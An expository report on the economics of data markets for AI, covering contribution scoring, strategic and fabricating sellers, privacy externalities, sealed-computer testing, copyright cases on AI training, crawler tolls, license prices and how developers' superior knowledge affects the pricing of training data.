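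The proof that copying never pays assumes that every dataset adds more when there is already more data. This assumption excludes the most important cases, those where data overlaps, because that is when copying pays under the ordinary Shapley value. The experiments with images of handwritten digits are more informative because they include overlapping data. One party held images of 0 and 8, and another held images of 2 and 8. As the second party registered up to five times, its combined share grew under the accuracy-based measure but stayed equal to the honest party's under the new one. In a separate test with ten parties and up to 50 copies, duplicates lowered the model's overall accuracy only slightly, which supports the assumption that copies don't change the model.

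The rule doesn't cover a shop that sells its counts but doesn't want a forecast. The proof also assumes that each copy's fee is the same as the original's, but a hospital that registered its copy with a task it could already do well would owe almost nothing.

### Contribution scores and hidden costs

The Shapley value divides money that buyers have already paid. Fan and colleagues point out that when a platform uses it to decide what to pay sellers whose costs are private, the sellers have a reason to misreport those costs, even if nobody copies anything.

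Suppose $X$ units of data are worth $12X - X^2/2$ to a buyer, and it costs each of two sellers $x^2/2$ to supply $x$ units. The platform asks the sellers for their costs and buys 4 units from each, which maximizes welfare. Suppose it pays each seller the value the buyer would lose if that seller were removed. Without one seller, the platform would buy 6 units from the other, and the buyer's value would fall from 64 to 54. Each seller is therefore paid 10 for data that cost 8 to supply, a profit of 2.

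If one seller claims to have twice its true costs, the platform buys only 2.4 units from it and 4.8 from the other. The seller's payment falls to 6.48, but its cost falls to 2.88, so its profit rises to 3.60. Welfare drops from 48 to 46.1. The lie is profitable because the platform replaces much of the missing data with data from the other seller. The first seller's score includes the value this preserves, with no deduction for the replacement data.

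A VCG payment does charge for it. Each honest seller gets 20 and makes a profit of 12, which the same lie would reduce to about 10.1. Fan and colleagues' version of Myerson's payment also gives 20. They prove that the two payments always agree when nothing restricts the amounts. If a language model developer is choosing shares of a training mix that must add up to 100%, the payments can differ, and Myerson's is then lower.

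In Fan and colleagues' simulation with one buyer and three sellers, a seller with a true cost factor of 5 earns the most by reporting 8 under Shapley payments and 9 under removal payments. Reporting 8 under Shapley payments raises the total of prediction error and data costs by 8%. They give an increase of 2% for removal payments, but they calculate it with a report of 6, and a report of 9 should raise the total more than a report of 8 does. The size of the problem depends on the market. In the two-seller example, a seller would gain almost nothing by lying under Shapley payments.

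Truthful payments also remove the reward for exact copies. If a file has a duplicate on the platform, the buyer can use the duplicate instead, so the file's owner gets at most what the duplicate's seller asks. A seller that listed a copy of its own file would be competing with itself. But two sellers with identical files and no costs get nothing, just as they did when the platform paid each seller for the effect of removing its file. This price is sensible because a second identical file costs nothing to supply and adds nothing to the forecast. Sellers who expect a share of what their data earns will probably still find it unfair.

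### Contributors who invent data

The sellers discussed so far have had real data. *Incentivizing Truthful Data Contributions in a Marketplace for Mean Estimation* (Chen, Clinton and Kandasamy, 2025) considers contributors who may not bother to collect it. A contributor that owes a broker 1,000 measurements could take ten, fit a bell curve to them and generate the other 990 from the curve. If the broker pays by the record, this is the contributor's most profitable option.

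Their remedy is to check contributors against each other. The contributor with the lowest collection costs gathers nearly all the data, and the one with the second lowest gathers a single measurement. The broker compares the two averages, and the larger the gap, the less buyers pay and the less the contributors earn. If one contributor is honest, the other does best by collecting the full amount and reporting it truthfully, so honesty is a Nash equilibrium. But if nobody else collects anything, the broker has nothing to compare a contributor's data with, and the contributor can invent it for free. Chen and colleagues prove that for this reason no useful rule can make honesty the best policy whatever the others do.

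The check costs the broker very little on average. If the two contributors' costs are \$1 and \$3 per measurement, the broker's equilibrium profit under any rule is at least \$2 lower than it would be with honest contributors, and the rule from Chen and colleagues comes close to that limit.

A single measurement is a very noisy check, though. If the broker deducts an amount proportional to the squared gap between the averages, going from 999 to 1,000 measurements hardly changes the gap, so the deduction has to be enormous before the last measurement is worth its \$1 cost to the contributor. The deduction then averages about \$1 million, for data that costs \$1,000 to collect, and its random variation is even larger than that average. The broker can offset the average with a fixed payment, but not the variation. If each contributor collected 500 measurements, the average deduction would be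 only about \$1,000, but half the data would come from the more expensive contributor.

The method also assumes that everyone measures the same quantity, so two honest shops with different customers would appear dishonest. One person who registers as both contributors can also invent two sets of data that agree perfectly.

### Equal revenue and unequal pay

Even when sellers are honest and their data is real, the platform's choices can decide who gets paid. Joseph, Song and Chaudhury (2026) note in *Fair Revenue Distribution in Data Markets* that several ways of matching data to buyers may bring in the same revenue but pay sellers very differently. If two labs offer equally good medical images and a buyer needs only one set, the platform may always pick the first lab, and the second would earn nothing.

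One proposal is to set a minimum payment for each seller and look for the assignment of data to buyers that earns the most while meeting all the minimums. This problem is NP-hard even with one type of buyer and the same minimum for every seller. When additional data brings diminishing returns, there is an efficient method, but it can fall short on both revenue and minimums by a factor that grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of sellers. For 100 sellers that logarithm is about 4.6, so a lab with a \$1,000 minimum might be guaranteed only about \$200, or less once the factors that the bound leaves out are included.

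Because copies are free, the platform could often give the buyer both labs' images and split the payment by Shapley value, instead of choosing between them. A guaranteed minimum also brings back the copying problem, since a lab that registers twice could claim the minimum twice. Joseph and colleagues leave strategic sellers to future work.

### When other people's data gives yours away

Sellers with unique records, such as people selling data about themselves, can still have little bargaining power. *Too Much Data* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2022) models a platform that wants to estimate a trait of each user, such as a taste or a habit. Users' traits are correlated, so each record also helps the platform estimate other people's traits.

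Suppose each trait has a variance of 1, and a record equals the trait plus independent noise, also with a variance of 1. A user who values privacy at $v$ loses $v$ if the platform learns the trait exactly, and proportionally less if it learns less. If other users' records have already reduced the variance by $L$, the user will sell for

$$p = v\,\frac{(1-L)^2}{2-L},$$

which is $v$ times the further reduction that the user's own record brings. A platform that makes take-it-or-leave-it offers pays exactly this. The table shows the price for $v = \$100$ when all the users' traits are equally correlated.

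| Other users who sell | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 0.9 | Correlation 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | \$50.00 | \$50.00 | \$50.00 |
| 1 | \$40.83 | \$22.20 | \$16.67 |
| 9 | \$24.04 | \$3.57 | \$0.91 |
| 99 | \$17.49 | \$1.11 | \$0.01 |

When the correlation is 0.9, the platform pays \$44.40 in total for two records, less than the \$50 it would pay for one alone. Two records cost less than one whenever the correlation is above about 0.85. When the correlation is 0.5, the price per record never falls below \$16.67, because part of each person's trait stays hidden no matter how many other people sell their data.

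Low prices can lead people to sell data that is worth more to them than to the platform. Suppose two users whose data have a correlation of 0.9 each value their privacy at \$200, while the platform values exact knowledge of either at \$100. The platform offers \$44.40 each and both accept. It gains about \$37, and each user ends up \$81 worse off. Neither can avoid the loss by refusing alone, because the other's record would still reveal \$81 worth of private information about the one who refused.

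If both refused, neither would want to start selling at \$44.40, since a lone seller loses privacy worth \$100. Both selling and both refusing are therefore stable outcomes. Acemoglu and colleagues assume that the platform gets the outcome it prefers, which seems reasonable when millions of users can't coordinate.

Competition between platforms doesn't solve the problem and can make it worse. Taxes set separately for each person could solve it, but a government would need to know how much each person values privacy. Acemoglu and colleagues propose a trusted intermediary that transforms each record before the platform sees it, removing what the record reveals about other people.

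A data union of the kind Galperti and colleagues describe could also help. A union selling the two records together would need at least \$251 to cover its members' loss of privacy. The pair is worth only \$125 to the platform, so there would be no sale.

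## Whether access to data can be controlled

A data union can turn down a low price only if the platform can't get the records somewhere else. Auctions, posted prices and subscriptions depend on the same condition, because few people will pay for data they can take for free.

In *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962), Kenneth Arrow pointed out that buyers can't tell what information is worth to them until they know it, and once they know it they have no reason to pay. He added that even a buyer who pays reveals some of the information by using it, and he doubted that any law could prevent this completely.

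The problem is most severe for a single fact, such as the name of a takeover target. The seller of a dataset can show a sample and keep the rest, but the sample can hold much of the dataset's value. The logistics firm that valued 40 records at \$800 values the first ten at \$500, so showing it those ten for free would give away more than 60% of the value.

### Selling the result and keeping the data

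*Direct and Indirect Sale of Information* (Admati and Pfleiderer, 1990) compares two ways to sell a stock forecast. The seller can send the forecast to investors, or run a fund that trades on it and sell shares in the fund. The fund's investors never see the forecast, so Arrow's problem doesn't arise.

The fund also controls how heavily its customers trade. Because it acts as a single trader for all of them, it avoids the competition that reduces traders' combined profits in Cong and colleagues' model. Its orders still move the price, which reveals part of the forecast.

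Agarwal and colleagues' platform applies the same idea to machine learning by returning only predictions. This protects the data less well when buyers supply the inputs. If a service's predictions come from a linear formula with ten inputs, a customer can work out the formula's 11 unknown numbers from 11 well-chosen queries. More complicated models take many more queries, but a competitor can train a model on a large number of bought answers, a technique called distillation.

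### Testing data inside a sealed computer

A buyer can also test data without seeing it by using a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor that hides its contents even from the machine's owner. For example, a shop and a logistics company could agree on a program that trains a model on the shop's counts and measures its accuracy on the company's demand records. Each sends its file to the environment in encrypted form. The program releases only the accuracy gain, so that is all the company learns about the shop's data if it decides not to buy.

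The environment also issues a certificate that the agreed program produced this result from these inputs, so neither side can fake the score. According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, such certificates can prove that a program fetched a weather report from a particular website, but not that the report is right. This limit matters little for the shop, because invented counts would score badly against real demand, but it matters more for data that a buyer can't test.

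Similar technologies offer only some of these protections. Verifiable computing produces a mathematical proof that a program ran correctly, without special hardware. But according to the survey, people often call such proofs "zero-knowledge" even when the proofs don't hide the data. Blockchains don't hide data by default either.

Sealed computers protect data during the test but not afterward. A buyer that pays for the file gets an ordinary copy, and one that receives a trained model may be able to get the model to repeat parts of its training data. The seal can also fail. TEE.fail, an attack demonstrated in October 2025, extracted secrets from Intel's and AMD's sealed environments with equipment that cost less than \$1,000. The attack requires physical access to the server, so a seller is safer if the server belongs to a cloud company with no interest in the data than if it belongs to the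 buyer.

### Agents that inspect for the buyer

An AI agent can inspect information that people read, such as a market report, on the buyer's behalf. In a design called the Information Bazaar, a language model reads the whole report and decides whether to buy it. If it decides not to, the marketplace can delete what the model read, whereas a human reader can't be made to forget it.

*Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2026) shows that a buyer can still be misled after reading everything the seller offers. Suppose a company thinks there is a 10% chance of a surge in demand next week. A seller has a report of unusually heavy foot traffic, which raises the chance to 40%. The seller also knows that a street festival caused some of the traffic, which lowers the chance to 20%. The company's gain is measured by the logarithm of the probability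 it gave to what actually happens, a standard way to score forecasts.

| What the company buys | Its forecast | Value the agent sees when it buys | Value given everything the seller knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10% | – | 0 |
| Traffic report only | 40% | 0.31 | −0.05 |
| Traffic report and festival notice | 20% | 0.04 | 0.04 |

The seller earns most by leaving out the festival, and the company would then have done better to buy nothing. (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh compare only the gains if the surge happens, 1.39 and 0.69, which puts the two offers in the same order.)

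One proposal is to let the agent buy information about the information on offer, and information about that, down to a fixed depth. Before paying for the traffic report, the agent could buy the festival notice from another seller, who would have a reason to offer it. The agent must remember what it bought at the deeper levels when it makes the final decision. Suppose a person can eat raw legumes, rice or boiled legumes, and the agent learns that raw legumes are toxic and that boiling removes the toxins. If the agent uses the second fact only to judge the first and then forgets it, the person ends up eating rice, although boiled legumes would have been better.

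Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh prove that a buyer who doesn't yet know what sellers will offer expects to do at least as well with this procedure as with any other that uses only information the buyer has paid for. They have also built a working server for it. But the procedure is limited by the sellers who take part. If nobody else knows about the festival, the agent can't buy anything that would correct the report.

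The seller has to trust that the marketplace deletes the agent's memory, which may require a sealed computer. A decision not to buy can also reveal information. If an owner tells its agent to buy a report only when it names a takeover target the owner doesn't already suspect, and the agent declines, the owner learns that its suspicions were probably right. An agent can judge a report by reading it, but nobody can tell how much a million records will improve a model without training one.

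### Text that anyone can read

None of these methods helps the owner of a public website, because anyone can already read its pages. AI developers have gathered much of their training data with crawlers, programs that download web pages automatically. *Market Design for AI* (Dai, Farboodi and colleagues, 2026) notes that they did so largely without getting the creators' consent or paying them. Whether owners can charge for this depends mainly on copyright law.

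In the United States, the central issue is fair use, a doctrine that permits some copying without permission. Judges consider the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much of it the user copied, and the effect on the market for the original.

The first federal appeals court to decide a case on AI training ruled for the data's owner. ROSS Intelligence, a startup, had built a legal search engine that competed with Thomson Reuters' Westlaw. It had about ten million court opinions, which are free for anyone to use, but it needed examples of which passages answer which questions. Westlaw's headnotes, which briefly summarize the points of law in each opinion, link to such passages. ROSS hired a company that wrote about 25,000 training memos, and the writers drew on thousands of headnotes for the questions. In September 2026, a unanimous panel held in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre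 GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc* (Montgomery-Reeves, 2026) that this was not fair use, because ROSS wanted to compete directly with Westlaw and used the headnotes for a very similar purpose.

Thomson Reuters had refused to sell ROSS a license, according to Sterne Kessler's *Third Circuit Probes Fair Use in Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*. Selling one would have lost it customers, and the court backed the refusal even though the data had reached ROSS in a reworked form. But ROSS's system only returned existing passages, unlike generative AI, which writes new text. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* notes that the court stressed this difference, and that copyright lawyers expect litigants to test the ruling in generative AI cases almost immediately.

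In those cases, the developers have mostly done better so far. In 2025, Judge William Alsup ruled that Anthropic's training on copyrighted books was fair use, but that it had no right to download millions of books from pirate websites. Another judge in the same district ruled for Meta, which had also used pirated books. Dai and colleagues point out that the judge limited this decision to the evidence in the case and said authors with stronger evidence might have won.

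The judges also disagree about whether a lost license fee counts as harm. Skadden's *Court Reverses Itself in AI Training Data Case* (2025) explains that the trial court in the ROSS case found that the copying hurt Thomson Reuters, partly because it affected the company's right to sell its data for training. The judges in the Anthropic and Meta cases refused to count such fees, because an owner loses a fee only if the developer needed a license. On appeal, ROSS argued that no market for such training data existed, since nobody else had used headnotes to train AI. Thomson Reuters replied that ROSS had created a market by paying a third party. If courts accept such payments as evidence of a market, each license that a developer signs makes it harder for the next developer to claim that it doesn't need one.

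The biggest case, which *The New York Times* brought against OpenAI in December 2023, is still open. Publishers in the litigation now assert rights in 10.8 million works. The judge had not ruled on fair use at the start of November 2026, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026). Law360's *DOJ Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Fair Use Defense In NYT IP Case* reports that the US Justice Department told the court that training on copyrighted text shouldn't expose developers to broad liability. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, supported neither side. It argued that training ChatGPT's models was probably fair use, but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers probably isn't.

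The law differs elsewhere. European Union law lets companies copy public text for data mining unless the owner has reserved its rights. A website can do this in a form that crawlers can read. In November 2025, a Munich court ruled that OpenAI had infringed copyright in song lyrics that its models had memorized. The same month, the High Court in London ruled that the image model Stable Diffusion was not itself an infringing copy of the pictures in its training data.

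### The Anthropic settlement

After Alsup's ruling, Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay \$1.5 billion to the authors and publishers of the pirated books. A second judge gave final approval in July 2026, rejecting objections that the amount was too small (Reuters, *US judge approves Anthropic's \$1.5 bil. settlement of copyright lawsuit*, 2026). The settlement covers more than 482,000 books at about \$3,000 each, and rights holders have claimed about 91% of them (Associated Press, *Judge approves a \$1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books*, 2026).

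The \$3,000 per book is a poor guide to what the right to train on a book is worth, because Anthropic paid it for pirating the books and got no license for future training. US law sets damages at a minimum of \$750 per infringed work and a maximum of \$150,000 if the infringement was willful. For 482,000 books, that is about \$360 million to \$72 billion. The settlement is roughly four times the minimum. Under Alsup's ruling, a developer could instead buy a printed copy for perhaps \$30, scan it and train on it without paying the author anything more.

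### Tolls for crawlers

Website owners can also try to keep crawlers out. The traditional method is a file called robots.txt, which lists the pages crawlers should not visit, but crawlers can ignore it. In July 2025, Cloudflare, whose network serves about a fifth of all websites, began blocking AI crawlers by default for new customers and started testing a way for site owners to charge crawlers for access. When a crawler requests a page, the server replies with a price instead of the page, and the crawler can repeat the request with an agreement to pay. The owner sets one price per request for the whole site.

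Really Simple Licensing, a standard that Reddit, Yahoo and other companies backed at its launch in September 2025, lets owners attach machine-readable license terms to their sites. An owner can ask for a fee each time an AI company crawls a page or each time an AI system uses the page in an answer. A fee per use follows the value of the page more closely, but only the AI company knows when it has used a page, so the owner has to rely on its reports.

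A toll works only on crawlers that identify themselves. A crawler can pretend to be an ordinary visitor's browser, or its operator can get the page from one of the many archives and websites that have already copied it. Blocking also doesn't affect text that developers collected years ago. Tolls can still be useful because they make it harder to collect data without permission, especially from fresh pages, such as today's news, which have fewer copies elsewhere.

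### What licenses have cost

Some developers pay for licenses while the law is unsettled, and a few of the terms are public. Reddit gave a total for its first contracts in its 2024 stock market listing documents. Informa, which owns the academic publisher Taylor & Francis, announced its Microsoft agreement to investors the same year. Authors made public the terms that HarperCollins offered them. *The Wall Street Journal*, which News Corp owns, reported the prices of the News Corp and *New York Times* licenses.

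| License | Price | Term | What the buyer gets | Exclusive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit, several buyers (January 2024) | \$203 million in total | Two to three years | Access to old and new posts | No, several companies have licenses |
| Informa to Microsoft (May 2024) | Over \$10 million at first, then yearly payments to 2027 | Until 2027 | Academic content and data | No |
| News Corp to OpenAI (May 2024) | Possibly over \$250 million, partly in credits for OpenAI's products | Five years | Current and archived articles, for answers and training | Not stated |
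| HarperCollins to an AI company (November 2024) | \$5,000 per book, half of it for the author | Three years | Selected older nonfiction books, for training | Not stated |
| *The New York Times* to Amazon (May 2025) | \$20–25 million a year | Several years | Articles and recipes, for summaries and training | Not stated |

The Informa, News Corp and *New York Times* prices cover more than the right to train on the data. News publishers also sell a steady supply of new articles and the right to show excerpts, and they haven't said how much of the price is for each. It is also unclear what usually happens when a license ends. A trained model keeps what it has learned unless the contract requires the developer to retire it. The public terms seldom show whether sellers can check how developers use the data, or whether a seller has promised one developer that no other will get a lower price.

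### How lawful scraping caps the price

A developer won't pay more for a license than the license improves on its best alternative, which is often to scrape the same pages. Let $V$ be the value of the licensed data to the developer and $s$ the share of that value it could get by scraping. Scraping costs $k$, and the developer expects to lose $L$ on average in lawsuits if it scrapes. The highest price it will pay is

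$$P = V - \max(0,\ sV - k - L).$$

Suppose a news archive is worth \$50 million to a developer.

| Situation | Share of value from scraping | Cost of scraping | Expected legal losses | Highest license price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scraping is clearly lawful | 80% | \$1 million | 0 | \$11 million |
| Lawful, but the site blocks most crawlers | 40% | \$4 million | 0 | \$34 million |
| A 20% risk of a \$100 million judgment | 80% | \$1 million | \$20 million | \$31 million |
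| A \$100 million judgment is certain | 80% | \$1 million | \$100 million | \$50 million |

In this example, legal doubt alone nearly triples what the publisher could charge, so part of what buyers pay for licenses today is probably insurance against losing in court. If courts decide that training is fair use, prices for training rights alone should fall, and publishers will depend more on selling what scraping can't provide, such as immediate access to new articles, clean files and the right to reproduce text in answers.

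The actual price may be well below the cap. If several publishers have archives that help a model equally, a developer can make them compete on price.

Lawful scraping also makes an exclusive license to train on a public website worthless, because the buyer's competitors can crawl the same pages. The earlier argument for selling to a single buyer therefore applies only to unpublished data, such as private company records, or to data that the law protects from copying.

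### Between free use and permission

If developers can take everything for free, creators have less reason to produce good work, and there are already signs of this. Dai and colleagues cite studies showing that visits to Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, fell significantly after chatbots arrived. Dai and colleagues argue that requiring permission for everything would also fail, even if negotiating with millions of creators cost nothing.

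A large AI company can hold down prices even when writers can refuse access to their work. Suppose each unit of quality in a writer's work is worth 10 to the only AI company in the market, and producing $q$ units costs the writer $q^2/2$. At a price of $p$ per unit, the writer produces $p$ units. The company's profit is then $(10-p)p$, which is highest at a price of 5. The writer produces 5 units, although 10 would be best for the two of them together. The writer could refuse to sell, but selling at 5 is still better than not selling.

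The AI company prefers material that is typical of what most people produce. Dai and colleagues prove that it therefore pushes prices for the most original creators' work furthest below the level that would be best for society. They call this the originality penalty, and it contradicts the usual expectation that scarce goods sell for higher prices.

The problem can also get worse over time. As models improve, people rely on them more when they write, so their work becomes more alike. Developers then train on this work, and the models get worse. According to Dai and colleagues, this can happen even if developers keep buying new work from people.

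The proposed remedy is an intermediary that negotiates for all creators together and divides the money according to what each contributes. Its payments can combine a fixed amount with a rate that reflects the full value of better work. In the example, the company could pay the writer 10 per unit minus a fixed 30. The writer would produce 10 units, receive 70 and keep 20 after costs, compared with 12.5 before. The company would keep 30 instead of 25.

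This assumes that the intermediary knows how much each creator contributes and acts in the creators' interest, and Dai and colleagues present it as a benchmark, not a finished policy. As with Galperti and colleagues' data union, much depends on who controls the intermediary. The intermediary also needs to be able to withhold the work. If training on public work requires no license, the company can reject the offer and use the work anyway, so collective bargaining complements copyright protection but is a poor substitute for it.

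### When the buyer knows more than the seller

In Arrow's account, the buyer knows too little about the information on offer. *Pricing Foundational Models and Pretraining Data in Knowledge Economy* (He, Yang and Zhao, 2026) argues that in the market for training data, the seller often knows too little. An AI developer can train a series of small models on a dataset and measure how fast they improve, while the owner has only a rough idea of how useful the data is.

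Suppose 100 owners each have a dataset, and half the datasets are worth 100 to a developer and half are worth 20. Each owner judges which kind they have, and is right 90% of the time. An owner whose data looks good should ask for 100, which brings in 90 on average. An owner whose data looks poor should ask for 20, because asking for 100 would bring in only 10 on average.

| True value | How the data looks to its owner | Number of datasets | Asking price | What the developer does |
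|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Good | 45 | 100 | Buys, and gains nothing |
| 100 | Poor | 5 | 20 | Buys, and gains 80 on each |
| 20 | Good | 5 | 100 | Declines |
| 20 | Poor | 45 | 20 | Buys, and gains nothing |

The developer makes a profit of 400, all of it from the five owners who underestimated their data. It buys those five datasets on the same terms as the 45 poor ones, so none of the 50 owners finds out which kind they had. He and his colleagues find that developers do best by hiding what they know in this way. In their model, developers keep this advantage even if testing is expensive, or if the two sides bargain instead of accepting a posted price. The advantage may discourage people from producing good data in the long run.

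Owners could protect themselves by asking for payment based on how much their data improves the model, but the developer measures the improvement on its own computers, with a copy of the data. An owner that hands over a copy for evaluation also faces Arrow's problem, because the developer then has the data before paying for it. Running the test on a sealed computer that reports the result to both sides would help with both problems, at least for small models.

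He and colleagues also explain why some training data is nearly worthless and some is very expensive. Suppose better data makes computing 20% more effective. A developer can then reach the same performance with a sixth less computing, saving about \$170,000 on a \$1 million training run and \$170 million on a \$1 billion run. The same dataset is therefore worth far more to a developer building the most capable models. Part of their model assumes that AI is a tool that only helps a human worker. This no longer fits systems that complete long tasks on their own, but the saving on computing doesn't depend on that assumption.

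Developers would pay at most the amount the data saves them, and public text sells for much less than that if scraping is lawful. Owners are best placed to charge close to that maximum if they have data that nobody can crawl, such as new work they commission from experts, and know roughly how much it improves a model.
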